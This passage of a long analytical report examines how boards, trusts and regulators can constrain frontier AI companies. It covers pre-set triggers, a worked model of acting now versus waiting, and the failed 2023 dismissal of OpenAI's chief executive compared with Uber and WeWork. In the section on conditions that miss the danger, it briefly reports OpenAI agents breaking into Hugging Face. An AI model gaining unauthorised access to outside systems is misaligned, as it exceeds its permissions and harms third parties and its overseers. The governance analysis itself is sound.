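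Accounts also differ on who at OpenAI was doing this work. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) cites an August report in the Financial Times that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said the research leaders for each area all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. In both accounts, different senior people are responsible for biological and cyber risks. That could make it clearer who must act when a model reaches a particular threshold. But Constantin thinks no single team now has an overview of all the risks, so a danger that combines several areas might be easier to miss.

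### When the rule is rewritten

A trigger is of little use if the people it binds can change it once complying becomes difficult. The Bank Board cut its capital requirement twice in 14 months as institutions struggled to meet it. Anthropic revised its policy before reaching the levels where it expected to have trouble complying, and by July 2026 the policy was at version 3.4. Some revision is reasonable for a new technology, since a rule nobody can meet doesn't protect anyone. But an outsider can't easily tell whether a company is correcting a mistake or escaping a commitment. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification.

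One solution is to give an outside body control over amendments. Under earlier versions of Anthropic's policy, the board could amend it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Requiring the trust's consent would give it a milder power than replacing directors. A company could also impose a six-month delay on any change that weakens a trigger, while letting stricter rules take effect at once. The company could still correct a bad rule, but not in the week before a release.

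Outsiders may weaken a rule too. Congress wrote forbearance into law in 1982, when enforcing the capital rules would have forced it to find money to repay savers. An outside body can protect a trigger better if it doesn't have to pay when the trigger takes effect. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, so they are in a better position than Congress was. They would still face the argument that pausing alone helps less careful competitors, which only a rule that also binds those competitors fully answers.

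### When people dispute the measurement

Even with a fixed rule, people can disagree about whether the condition has been met. Suppose a model must not be able to complete half of all attacks of a certain kind, and it completes 18 of the 40 that testers try, or 45%. With so few examples, the usual margin of error is about 15 percentage points, so the model's true success rate could be from 30% to 60%. The company can release the model if the overseer has to prove that it is over the limit, but must wait if the company has to prove that it is under. With the same margin of error, who has the burden of proof decides the outcome for any result from 15 to 25 successes.

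When the possible harm is severe, the natural reply is to put the burden of proof on the company. Anthropic says it applied its safeguards as a precaution when it couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold, and OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra while that was still uncertain. This causes more false alarms, which are tolerable if the action is a short delay or an extra safeguard, but much less tolerable if it is an indefinite halt. People will demand stronger evidence before taking stricter action.

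Overseers can also choose a condition that needs little interpretation. Experts can argue for months about whether a model would help someone make a weapon, but there is usually a record of whether it contacted a computer outside the test. An independent tester would also help, because a company that tests its own models has a reason to be less thorough. These remedies work only if overseers learn the results in time to act.

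### When the condition misses the danger

A trigger can work exactly as written and still fail, as prompt corrective action did when regulators waited for capital to fall. Similarly, OpenAI had not placed any model at the Critical level when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The framework's thresholds measure what a model can do, but the attack also depended on how the agents behaved and how well OpenAI had isolated them. OpenAI's later decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra also depended on how the model behaved.

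Overseers can add triggers for earlier signs of trouble, as GAO recommended for banks. For an AI company, these might include any unauthorised access to an outside system, or a test result that the engineers can't explain within a week. The second is broad enough that it could catch dangers nobody has listed, which existing frameworks handle worst. Stelling and colleagues gave most companies close to zero for their commitments to look for unknown risks.

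No list of triggers will be complete, so overseers also need to be free to act before a trigger requires it. The American bank regulators had that freedom and often didn't use it, perhaps because a later mandatory step made it easier to put off a voluntary one. A trigger could deal with this by requiring a decision instead of a particular action. For example, if a bank had been on the watch list for six months, its supervisor would have to intervene or sign a statement explaining why not.

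## What the disagreement turns on: a worked model

The four views differ largely over facts. A director has good reason to keep talking if she expects staff and investors to reverse any dismissal within a week, and good reason to act now if she expects to lose her seat next spring. A small model shows how much each expectation matters. Its numbers are made up, but anyone can replace them and see whether the answer changes.

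### Acting now or waiting

An overseer suspects that a project is dangerous. She can intervene decisively now, or use quiet influence and decide again later.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *q* | Chance that the danger is real | 0.3 |
| *H* | Harm from a real danger that nobody stops | 100 |
| *C* | Cost of intervening, such as a late launch or upheaval among staff | 5 |
| *p*₁ | Chance that an intervention now holds | 0.4 |
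| *k* | Share of the danger that quiet influence removes | 0.1 |
| *m* | Chance that a real danger strikes before she gets a second chance | 0.2 |
| *s* | Chance that her power survives until then | 0.8 |
| *p*₂ | Chance that a later intervention holds, if her power has survived | 0.7 |

If she acts now, she pays *C* whether or not the danger is real. An intervention that holds stops the danger. If it fails, she loses all her influence and can do nothing more. Her expected loss, meaning the average over many such cases, is

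*C* + (1 − *p*₁)*qH* = 5 + 0.6 × 0.3 × 100 = 23.

If she waits, quiet influence lowers the chance of a real danger from 30% to 27%. The danger may then strike before her second chance and do its full harm. Otherwise she learns that it is real and acts. This works only if her power has survived and the intervention holds, which has a chance of 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. Her expected loss is

(1 − *k*)*q*[*mH* + (1 − *m*)(*C* + (1 − *s* × *p*₂)*H*)] = 0.27 × [20 + 0.8 × (5 + 44)] ≈ 16.

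Waiting is better by about seven units. In 100 such cases, the harm occurs in 18 if she always acts at once and in about 15 if she waits, which accounts for three of the seven units. The other four come from the loss caused by intervening itself. If she always acts at once, she intervenes 100 times, including 70 times when nothing is wrong. If she waits, she intervenes about 22 times.

Quiet influence contributes little here. Even if it removed none of the danger, waiting would lose about 18, still less than 23. Most of the benefit of waiting comes from learning whether the danger is real and having a better chance of success later.

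### Why a later attempt might do better

*A Theory of Corporate Boards and Forced CEO Turnover* (Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu, 2012) offers an explanation for why an intervention could have a 40% chance of holding today and 70% in a few months. In its model, each director forms a private impression of the chief executive, and then the board votes on whether to dismiss her. If a director votes against her and loses, she can punish him, for instance by denying him another term. A majority may therefore think she is incompetent and still keep her, because none of them is confident that enough of the others will vote to dismiss her. Once the damage is public, each director can expect more support, but by then the company has lost more value.

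A modest change in each colleague's willingness to support a motion can greatly change its chance of passing. The director in the earlier example needs three votes from her six colleagues. If each of them independently has a 40% chance of supporting her, her motion passes 46% of the time. If each has a 55% chance, it passes 74% of the time.

Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu also show that good public news can make a board worse at its job. A director with private doubts sees that the news gives his colleagues less reason to agree with him, so he keeps quiet. A popular product could have this effect on a director worried about its safety. In their model, directors who own more shares act sooner because they lose more by waiting. This helps less with AI safety, since much of the harm could fall on people outside the company and barely affect the share price.

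### How the answer changes

| Case | Loss from acting now | Loss from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 23 | 16.0 |
| *m* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.5 | 23 | 22.95 |
| *m* = 0.5, *s* = 0.5 and *p*₁ = 0.6 | 17 | 22.95 |
| *H* = 1,000, other values as at first | 185 | 150 |
| *q* = 1, other values as at first | 65 | 53 |

If half of real dangers strike early and the overseer has only a 50% chance of keeping her power, acting and waiting are almost equally bad. If an intervention now also has a 60% chance of holding, acting is clearly better. Two overseers could therefore agree about how dangerous a project is and still disagree about whether to act now or wait.

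The last two rows are more surprising. Making the harm ten times worse does not make acting now the better choice, because it increases the expected loss from a failed intervention as well as from waiting. However large *H* becomes, acting now is better only if it has at least about a 50% chance of holding, if the other values stay the same. Being certain that the danger is real is not enough either. The overseer then has no need to wait to find out, but waiting still gives her a better chance of winning. Someone who argues that she should act today therefore needs to show, besides catastrophic harm, that she is likely to succeed or that a later attempt would probably come too late.

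Waiting forever is a different matter. An overseer who relies on quiet influence and never intervenes has an expected loss of (1 − *k*)*qH*, or 27. Acting now is better than that if

*C* + (1 − *p*₁)*qH* < (1 − *k*)*qH*,

which simplifies to *p*₁ > *k* + *C*/(*qH*). With the original values, the right-hand side is 0.1 + 5/30, or about 0.27. A 40% chance of success is therefore enough to make acting now better than never acting, although waiting and then acting is better still.

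A defender of quiet influence can reply that it removes far more than a tenth of the danger. If it removed half, an immediate intervention would need a 67% chance of success to be the better choice. But once the overseer knows that the danger is real, intervening is better if its chance of success is above 15%, even if quiet influence could remove another tenth of the danger. The model therefore supports waiting only if the overseer will intervene once she learns that the danger is real.

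### The option value of delay

Economists call the benefit of being able to decide later "option value". Arrow and Fisher's argument about developing natural land depends on it (*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, 1974). Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) applies a similar idea to companies, which may do better to delay building a factory until they know what its product will sell for.

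Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, pointed out that delay has this value only if the decision maker learns something by waiting and can still act on it. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains that the two traditions measure different things, although Fisher had argued that they measure the same thing. Arrow and Fisher measure the value of learning to someone who has already decided to wait, while Dixit and Pindyck measure what someone gains from being able to postpone a decision instead of having to choose now or never.

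If the overseer had to choose now or never, she would act now and lose 23. Being able to wait cuts her loss to 16, so the option to postpone is worth about 7. To find the value of learning, suppose she waits but learns nothing. She has to intervene without knowing whether the danger is real, and her colleagues are no easier to convince, so *p*₂ is only 0.4. She then loses about 24.8, more than if she had acted at once. Of this, 5.4 comes from dangers that strike early, 4.7 from intervening itself and 14.7 from dangers she fails to stop. Learning reduces the loss from 24.8 to 16, so it is worth about 8.8.

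Option value can favour acting early as well as waiting. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) explains that unrecoverable policy costs are a reason to wait for better information, while lasting damage from pollution is a reason to act early. The overseer faces both kinds of irreversibility, because she can't recover the influence she loses in a failed intervention or undo harm that happens before she intervenes.

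In Pindyck's first model, a regulator can pay a fixed cost to end emissions, while the harm from each unit of pollution rises and falls unpredictably. The regulator should wait until the harm exceeds the level at which an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would favor acting. With a discount rate of 4% a year, no trend in the harm and a volatility of 20% a year, Pindyck's formula implies waiting until the harm is twice that level. But his regulator can adopt the policy at any time. An overseer whose allies may leave the board has a weaker reason to wait, because it may lose the chance to intervene.

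An overseer who holds back keeps her own option to intervene, but she may let the company do something that nobody can reverse. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study how a regulator should restrain a company. They recommend capping how fast the company can scale up the technology and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. They prove that this gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the company privately knows, and that any other rule with the same guarantee could later stop being worth keeping. Their proof assumes that the regulator can enforce the cap, which a board can't assume if it doubts whether its orders would hold.

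### Where the four views part

People who want to keep influence tend to think that an intervention now would probably fail (low *p*₁), that quiet influence removes much of the danger (high *k*) and that an overseer will still have her power when she needs it (high *s*). These beliefs support waiting, but to justify never acting, they must also think that she would be unlikely to succeed even after the danger became clear.

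Supporters of decisive action expect dangers to strike early and unused power to fade, so they estimate a high *m* and a low *s*. They also doubt that *p*₂ is much higher than *p*₁, because a chief executive who uses the delay to win over directors might cancel out the effect of better evidence.

Those who favour escalating in steps expect the early steps to raise *p*₂ without using up the overseer's power. If those steps only warn the company's leaders, both *p*₂ and *s* could fall.

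Supporters of pre-set triggers worry especially about *s*. An overseer may keep her seat and votes but lose the will to use them, which has the same effect as losing her power. If a trigger raises *s* from 0.5 to 0.9 and the other values stay at their original levels, the loss from waiting falls from 20.5 to 14.5. If half of real dangers strike early, the loss falls only from about 23 to 19, because a trigger does nothing about harm that occurs before its condition is met.

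### What the model leaves out

A successful intervention might deter other companies from taking similar risks. This favours acting now, which succeeds in 40 cases out of 100, while waiting leads to a successful intervention in only 12. But each success would have to prevent about 25 units of harm elsewhere to make up the seven-unit difference. A failed intervention could also embolden other companies, which would reduce the benefit.

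The model also leaves out competitors who carry on after the overseer intervenes. Suppose that whenever she prevents the harm at her company, there is an even chance that a competitor causes it anyway. She then loses 29 by acting now, 28.5 by never acting and 23.5 by waiting. So an intervention that is worth the risk when there is only one company may not be worth it in a race.

Rivals might slow down too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can each race ahead, slow down or pause while safety research advances at a steady rate. If either goes beyond what safety research can support, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. Suppose racing makes both companies' profits grow by 20% a year, and safety research advances at half their top speed. If both keep pace with safety research, their profits grow by only 10% a year. If racing carries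 a constant risk of disaster, both earn more by racing unless that risk exceeds about 10% a year.

Fudenberg and Koh find that the companies race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high. In between, they might do either. An overseer who slowed one company in that middle range might help both settle on restraint, but at low risk she would probably let the rival get ahead. Restraint is also harder to sustain when companies can hide progress from each other, which gives outside evaluators another way to help. The companies in this model care about disaster only because it would end their profits, so leaders who also cared about the public would have more reason to slow down.

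The overseer has only two choices in the worked model, although a real board could take intermediate steps such as a short delay. She also knows all the probabilities, which no real overseer does. If *p*₁ is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6, the average loss from acting now is still 23, but the loss is 29 or 17 depending on which value is correct. That difference matters if she has promised to keep the risk below a certain level.

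In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) studies a regulator in that position. The regulator promises to cap the monthly risk of losing control of AI and to delay development by no more than a year, but it has to commit before it knows how productive safety research will be. In Gan's main scenario, it can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. That assumption comes from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. Waiting for better evidence would leave people exposed to the earlier models, so the regulator may have to choose a rule that works even if safety research is less productive than it hopes.

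Finally, some duties do not depend on outcomes. A director who has promised staff that she will oppose a release may owe it to them to vote against it even if she expects to lose. A prosecutor may think the law should apply equally to every company, whether or not a lawsuit would make the company being sued safer. Such duties can determine what an overseer should do without showing whether it will work.

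### Four questions of fact

With the original values, waiting is better than acting now. Four questions of fact could change that:

1. **Does a decisive intervention hold?** Acting now becomes better if it has more than about a 63% chance of holding.
2. **Does unused power last?** Acting now becomes better if the overseer's chance of keeping her power while she waits falls below about 34%.
3. **Does acting cost cooperation?** The model assumes that a failed intervention destroys all her influence. If she had more than about an 83% chance of keeping her influence and being able to try again, acting now would be better.
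4. **Do overseers learn in time?** Acting now becomes better if more than about 71% of real dangers strike before she has learned enough to act.

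## Whether a decisive intervention holds

The best-documented decisive intervention at a frontier AI company did not hold. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, but he was back within five days. Why it failed matters to other overseers, because they can avoid that board's mistakes but can do much less to stop staff and investors from leaving.

### Four votes out of six

OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary. Its bylaws let a majority of the nonprofit's directors remove any other director in writing, without a meeting or any warning. The board had nine members at the start of 2023, but three left that year and nobody replaced them. The six who remained were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Altman's opponents now needed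 four votes for a majority, rather than the five they would have needed on the old board.

Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, excerpts of which appeared on an online forum. He gave this sworn pretrial testimony in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said he had not thought the removal feasible until most of the directors were no longer "obviously friendly" with Altman. The headline of The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) makes a stronger claim, but in the deposition he said he had collected screenshots because the independent directors asked for them.

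The majority against Altman was fragile. In October 2023 Toner had published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever recalled, praised Anthropic. Sutskever discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported the idea. Toner later said that Altman had lied to other directors to try to remove her. If she had left, Altman's opponents would have led by three votes to two, and one new director friendly to him would have produced a tie.

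### The case against Altman

The directors have never pointed to one decisive offence. Testifying by video at the trial in May 2026, Toner described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). McCauley said that senior managers had also raised concerns and that Altman's behaviour had caused repeated crises (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Toner had given examples in May 2024, saying that Altman had not told the board that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund and had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said that two executives had described psychological abuse and supplied screenshots.

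Sutskever set out his evidence in a 52-page memo, which he sent to the three independent directors as a disappearing email. It accused Altman of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the board's discussions if he knew about them. He also wrote a memo about Brockman, which may be why Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's investigation in *The New Yorker* described about 70 pages of material.

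Some of the memo was hearsay. In it, Sutskever claimed that the start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who was repeating a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. Murati was also his source for the claim that Altman had lied to her about whether a colleague thought the GPT-4 Turbo model needed a safety review. Under questioning, Sutskever said he did not know whether the model had had that review. He had named people the directors might want to interview, but he did not recall discussing with the directors whether to interview them. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

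Later evidence supports the general complaint better than these episodes. Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things and was sometimes deceptive with her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Farrow said that he and Marantz had interviewed more than 100 people and seen unpublished internal memos, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. Some of the memos came from Dario Amodei, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Amodei, Sutskever and Murati all later founded competing companies, so they may gain if OpenAI's reputation suffers. Sutskever also has a reason to protect it, since he still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he gave his deposition.

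Altman told the court that he was honest and trustworthy, disputing testimony that he was not. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury sided with him and OpenAI on 18 May 2026. But the jury was deciding Musk's claims that the two had abandoned OpenAI's charitable mission, and it did not rule on whether the board had good reason to dismiss Altman.

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
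| The directors no longer trusted Altman | Their own accounts and the outside review | Established |
| They acted without a full inquiry | The outside review; Sutskever also called the process rushed | Established |
| Altman often misled directors and executives | Testimony from Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Murati; Altman denies being dishonest | Disputed |
| Worries about safety led to the dismissal | The review found that they did not; Toner says Altman misinformed the board about safety processes | Disputed |
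| Altman lied about the review of GPT-4 Turbo | Sutskever's memo, at second hand | Alleged |
| Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behaviour | Sutskever's memo, at third hand | Alleged |

The dispute about safety is partly about definitions. The law firm WilmerHale's outside review treated product safety and the breakdown of trust as separate issues. A director who thinks she is getting false answers about safety checks might not separate them, because she can't judge the product without reliable answers. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a board could not accept a chief executive releasing a model without a safety review and lying about it, even if the model turned out to be safe. However, Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer as an expert, and he assumed the facts they gave him were true.

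### From the dismissal to Altman's return

Four directors, Sutskever and the three independents, signed the papers dismissing Altman on Thursday 16 November, according to The Verge Today (2026). The papers named Murati as interim chief executive. The rest happened quickly:

- **Friday 17 November.** The directors told Altman on a video call around noon in California, with five to ten minutes' notice. Microsoft's executives heard about a minute before the public did, although Microsoft had invested $13 billion, a figure from Jones (2023), in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*. In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no example. It also said that Brockman would lose the chair and keep his job. He resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed.
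- **Saturday.** Investors pressed for Altman's return. The directors agreed in principle to resign, but let a deadline pass. Around the same time, they discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever recalled that he had opposed it, that the other directors were more open to it, and that the talks soon ended because Anthropic saw practical obstacles. He did not know which side had made the first approach.
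- **Sunday.** Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Murati wanted to rehire them. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming company Twitch.
- **Monday.** Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there, and offered to match the pay of OpenAI employees who joined them. OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Early reports counted about 500 signatures, but people kept signing until there were about 745, or 97% of the 770 employees. Sutskever was one of them, and he apologised in public for his part in the dismissal.
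- **Tuesday 21 November.** Late that evening, the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. It was already Wednesday on the East Coast, so some accounts date his return to 22 November.

The board did not concede everything in the settlement. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, but D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back immediately, and Altman accepted an outside inquiry into his conduct.

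### Why the board lost

People usually blame the reversal of Altman's firing on how the board carried it out, the power of staff and investors to take the company elsewhere, or the weakness of the case against him. Each explanation predicts different events that week.

Several people who might have accepted the decision turned against the board because it surprised them and didn't explain itself, which is what we would expect if poor execution was to blame. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from the directors and described what he saw as "amateur city", according to Courthouse News. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* reports that Shear threatened to resign unless the board showed him evidence of wrongdoing, even though it had given him his job. Murati had supplied much of the evidence, but within two days she was working to bring Altman back. She testified that she had feared the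 company would blow up.

The board was also badly prepared for the reaction. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. According to CTech, he avoided the internet over the weekend and at first did not know about the staff revolt or Microsoft's plans. He later said the board had rushed because its members were inexperienced. According to OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review, the directors had shortened the process, given important stakeholders no warning and never let Altman answer their concerns. They had also expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise OpenAI.

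The directors had some reason for secrecy, however. Suppose they had interviewed ten people to check the memo, and each interview had a 5% chance of alerting Altman. He would then have had a 40% chance of finding out before the vote. He could have used the time to win over a director or warn investors, as he did successfully once he knew. But the directors could still have explained the decision more fully after the vote by preparing a longer statement, with examples that did not expose their sources. They could have shown it to Murati before asking her to take over. They could also have suspended Altman while a law firm investigated, which would have been easier to defend than dismissing him permanently without an inquiry.

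Weak evidence against Altman is harder to blame for the board's loss of support. If it was the cause, the people who turned against the board should have seen the evidence and found it unconvincing. Most of the staff had seen only a short public statement when they signed the letter. Sutskever, who had seen more than almost anyone, testified that he changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed, not because he had decided that the memo was wrong. Weak evidence may still have contributed indirectly, because a board that has not checked its main allegations has good reason not to publish them. The lack of an inquiry could therefore explain some of the silence that lost the board support.

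The review found that the board was free to dismiss Altman but did not have to, so it doesn't settle whether the grounds were good enough. Taylor, who became the board's chair, said the review also concluded that the directors acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024) quotes Toner and McCauley's reply that deception and resistance to oversight "should be unacceptable". A board might dismiss a chief executive it can't trust even if it can't prove misconduct to outsiders, but it then needs support that doesn't depend on proof.

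OpenAI's board had little such support, because the people who could defeat it did not need to win a vote. The American Bazaar reported that within 24 hours of the dismissal, Microsoft had finished the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and perhaps many of their colleagues. OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for computing power. The directors controlled the company through a nonprofit, but the company was worth little without its researchers and computers. If this structure alone decided the outcome, better preparation would not have changed it.

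The concessions that OpenAI's board won show that it had some power. Microsoft at first expressed confidence in OpenAI under its new leadership, and nobody knows how many of the 745 employees who threatened to leave would have done so. Nadella testified that he had worried that employees would leave en masse and had wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining a competitor. He might have backed a stable successor if there had been one.

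The employees had several reasons to sign. Many admired Altman, but the dismissal also endangered a planned sale of their shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a valuation of $86 billion for OpenAI. Toner said that some had feared retaliation if they did not support him. Their decisions also depended on one another. An employee could safely stay if she expected one colleague in ten to leave, but if she expected nine in ten to leave, the company might soon be worthless. The same workforce could therefore have settled down or walked out, depending on what people believed in the first few days.

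The most likely explanation is that the decision could be reversed because the board relied on people it did not control, and that poor execution made the reversal easy. Everyone had somewhere to go after Microsoft's offer, and the board's silence gave them little reason to stay. A better-prepared board would have had a better chance of making its decision hold, but it would still have relied on people outside its control.

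### Uber and WeWork

Uber's investors forced out its co-founder and chief executive, Travis Kalanick, in June 2017, and he never got the job back. Four months earlier, a former engineer, Susan Fowler, had published an account of sexual harassment at the company. Uber hired Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, and his law firm to investigate its culture. The board adopted all of the firm's recommendations, and Kalanick went on leave. A week later, five large investors demanded his resignation in a letter. According to *The New York Times*, they held about 40% of the votes, and he gave in after hours of argument.

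For months, the removal looked as if it might not last. Uber had no successor ready, so a committee of executives ran the company. More than 1,000 employees signed a petition for Kalanick's return. He was still a director with the right to fill two more board seats, and he filled them that September without consulting the other directors. Benchmark, one of the five investors, had already sued him to take that right away. The removal became secure only after the board appointed Dara Khosrowshahi as chief executive at the end of August and the Japanese investor SoftBank bought a large stake the following January, in a deal that ended the founders' extra voting rights. Kalanick left the board at the end of 2019.

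WeWork, the office-rental company, is an even clearer case of money overcoming formal power. In 2019 its co-founder, Adam Neumann, controlled the company through shares with extra votes. That August, WeWork published its accounts to sell shares to the public, and its losses and Neumann's conflicts of interest alarmed investors. The sale collapsed, and the company was weeks from running out of cash. SoftBank, its largest outside investor, wanted him out. He resigned as chief executive on 24 September and gave up his majority of the votes. In October SoftBank rescued the company and offered him a package worth as much as $1.7 billion to leave altogether.

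| | OpenAI, 2023 | Uber, 2017 | WeWork, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wanted the founder out | Four directors, three of whom held no shares | Five investors with about 40% of the votes | SoftBank and several directors |
| What the main investors did | Pressed for his return | Demanded that he go | Demanded that he go, then rescued the company |
| What the staff did | About 97% threatened to leave | More than 1,000 asked for his return, but there was no mass departure | No large campaign to bring him back |
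| Who took over | Two interim chiefs in three days, neither of whom would defend the decision | A committee, then an outsider after two months | Two senior executives, at once |
| Result | Reversed within five days | Held | Held |

The clearest difference is that Uber and WeWork needed cash from the people who wanted the founder out, while at OpenAI the investors it needed sided with the founder. SoftBank could also pay WeWork's founder, Neumann, to leave. OpenAI's directors had nothing similar to offer Altman, who said he held no shares in the company.

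Staff loyalty mattered less at Uber because employees who left could not have taken its drivers, customers or city licences with them. Researchers at an AI company can take much of what they know to a competitor, though they would have to leave the model weights behind. The succession at Uber was almost as disorderly as the one at OpenAI, which suggests that a company can survive for some time without a permanent chief executive if nobody threatens to withdraw its money or staff.

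These three famous cases are not a representative sample, and investors' interests explain much of why the outcomes differed. Kalanick and Neumann had become a threat to their companies' value. An overseer who dismisses a chief executive for taking risks with public safety may be removing someone who makes investors richer. Her chances of making the dismissal hold are probably closer to those of OpenAI's board than to those of Uber's investors.

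### What a removal needs

A board that is considering a dismissal can use these cases to judge its chances:

- **Money.** The investors and suppliers the company can't do without must accept the decision, or at least be unable to replace the company quickly.
- **Staff.** Enough of the people who are hard to replace must stay, whatever they think of the decision.
- **A successor.** Someone the staff respect must agree to take over, after seeing the evidence and knowing who will object.
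- **Reasons.** The board must have something it can say in public, based on evidence that it has checked at first hand.

Some of these conditions can make up for others. Uber's investors had no successor ready, but they managed because they had money and a published scandal. OpenAI's board had none of the four conditions. Murati had agreed to take over, but she stopped supporting the board before the weekend was over.

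In the worked model, acting now becomes the better choice when a removal has a 63% chance of holding. Suppose it will hold only if investors accept it, the staff stay and the successor remains loyal, and that these three conditions are independent. If each is 80% likely, the removal has only about a 51% chance of holding. Each would have to be about 86% likely to reach 63%. In practice the conditions tend to be correlated, since a successor is more likely to remain loyal if the investors accept the removal. This improves the odds if the most important ally sides with the board and worsens them if not.

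A board can learn some of this without revealing its plans. It can find out how long the company could last without its main supplier, which employees the company most needs to keep, and whether a share sale is coming up. OpenAI's directors would have learned much more by asking Microsoft directly, but they could not have been sure that Nadella would keep the conversation private.

Dismissal is also the hardest intervention to sustain, because it threatens a person with loyal friends and everyone else has to accept a different future. Few engineers would resign over a three-week delay to one product, and investors would spend more on fighting the delay than they would lose by waiting. The events of 2023 are therefore weak evidence that a board could not block a release. There is also no good public evidence that a board could, because no frontier AI company's board is known to have done so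 against its leaders' wishes.

### What changed at OpenAI

Within four months, Altman had regained his seat on the board. In March 2024, when the review ended, the board expressed full confidence in him and elected three more directors with backgrounds in philanthropy, law and business. D'Angelo was the only remaining director who had voted for the dismissal. Altman said he should have handled a dispute with a former board member "with more grace and care". Sutskever left the company that May.

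The new board did adopt new governance guidelines and a stricter conflict-of-interest policy, create more board committees and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. The hotline could help directors avoid relying on one executive's screenshots, as the old board did. But no public record shows whether they have learned anything important from it.

Other changes went against what the dismissed directors had wanted. Nadella called for changes in OpenAI's governance during the crisis, and Microsoft then obtained a non-voting seat at board meetings, which it gave up in July 2024. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI and testified for Musk's side, said that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety. She left after OpenAI decided to dissolve her team, which studied the risks of highly capable AI. OpenAI had already broken up another safety team, Superalignment,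 when Sutskever and its other leader left in May 2024. But Campbell also said that OpenAI had been shifting from research towards products throughout her years there, so some of this might have happened under the old board.

A second dismissal of Altman now seems less likely. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, writes that the new directors are putting more pressure on the company to deliver returns to investors, and sees little chance of another dramatic termination. Defenders of quiet influence warn of this risk. The failed attempt removed three of the people most willing to challenge Altman, and everyone who might try again has seen what happened to them.

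### If the directors had waited

The directors may still have been right to act. Their majority depended on Toner's seat, on three vacancies that the board would eventually fill, and on Sutskever, who changed sides within days. In the worked model, an intervention with a 40% chance of holding is still better than waiting if the overseer has less than about a 34% chance of keeping her power. The directors could reasonably have thought their chances were that low.

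Waiting another year might have given the directors better evidence, but it would probably also have strengthened Altman's position. By May 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, about ten times its valuation in the 2023 share sale. Employees and investors with that much more to lose would have been harder to persuade.

A delay of a few weeks is easier to defend, because it might have given the board time to hire a law firm, speak to the people named in the memo and prepare a successor. But a leak could have ended the attempt before it began, and Altman might then have had Toner removed without any inquiry or public dispute. Neither the outside review nor the trial could determine what would have happened after such a delay.

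We also cannot say how much safer OpenAI would have been if the dismissal had held. Murati might have run the company more cautiously, or Altman and most of the researchers might have continued their work at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could have dismissed them.

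## Whether unused power keeps its value

Since the failed dismissal of 2023, neither Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust nor the OpenAI Foundation is known to have used its power against company leaders. They may be saving it for an emergency. In the worked model, waiting is better if an overseer has at least about a 34% chance of still having her power when she needs it. With a 10% chance of losing it each year, she stays above that threshold for ten years, but with a 20% chance she falls below it within five.

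### The trust's seats on Anthropic's board

The trust holds a single Class T share, which it cannot sell and which earns it nothing. The share lets the trustees, voting as a unit, elect and remove the Class T directors. Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that these directors would make up a majority of the "authorized members" of the board, a count that includes empty seats, which cast no votes.

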